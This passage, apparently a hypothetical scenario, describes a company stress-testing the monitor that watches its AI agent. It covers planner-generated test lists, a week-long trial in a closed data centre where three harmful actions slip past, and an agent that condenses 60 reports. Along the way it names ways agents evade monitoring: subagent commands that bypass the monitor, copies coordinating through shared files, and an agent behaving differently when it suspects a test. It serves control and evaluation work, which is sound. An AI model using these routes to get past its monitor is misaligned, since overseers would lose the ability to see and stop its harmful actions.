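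A model from another developer then splits the same root question. Its list includes tests that run for several days. The company's tests all ended after an hour, so the planner adds the longer ones. An engineer who has been training the agent to write shorter reasoning reads the full plan and realises that the monitor relies on that reasoning, so the safety lead stops the training. A single agent that attempts the whole question finds that subagents can run commands that bypass the monitor, and the company closes that route.

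The company next runs several copies of the agent for a week in a closed-off data centre. They take 25,000 actions in total, so the planner expects 0.2 harmful ones to get past the monitor. Three do. If the estimate were right, that many would get past in only about one in 900 such trials. All three came from copies that had shared files, whereas the earlier tests had run one copy at a time. The company repeats the trial with the copies kept apart, and no harmful actions get past the monitor.

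Finally, an agent condenses the 60 test reports into five pages. The summary shows that every report assumes the tested agent behaves the same way in a test as in real use. The trial in the data centre depends on the same assumption, so passing it wouldn't confirm that the assumption is true. The company can give a team the missing subtask of finding out whether the tested agent can tell recordings of tests from recordings of real work. If it usually can, the low rate of harmful attempts may reflect only how it behaves when it suspects a test, and people should keep reviewing its actions during the month.
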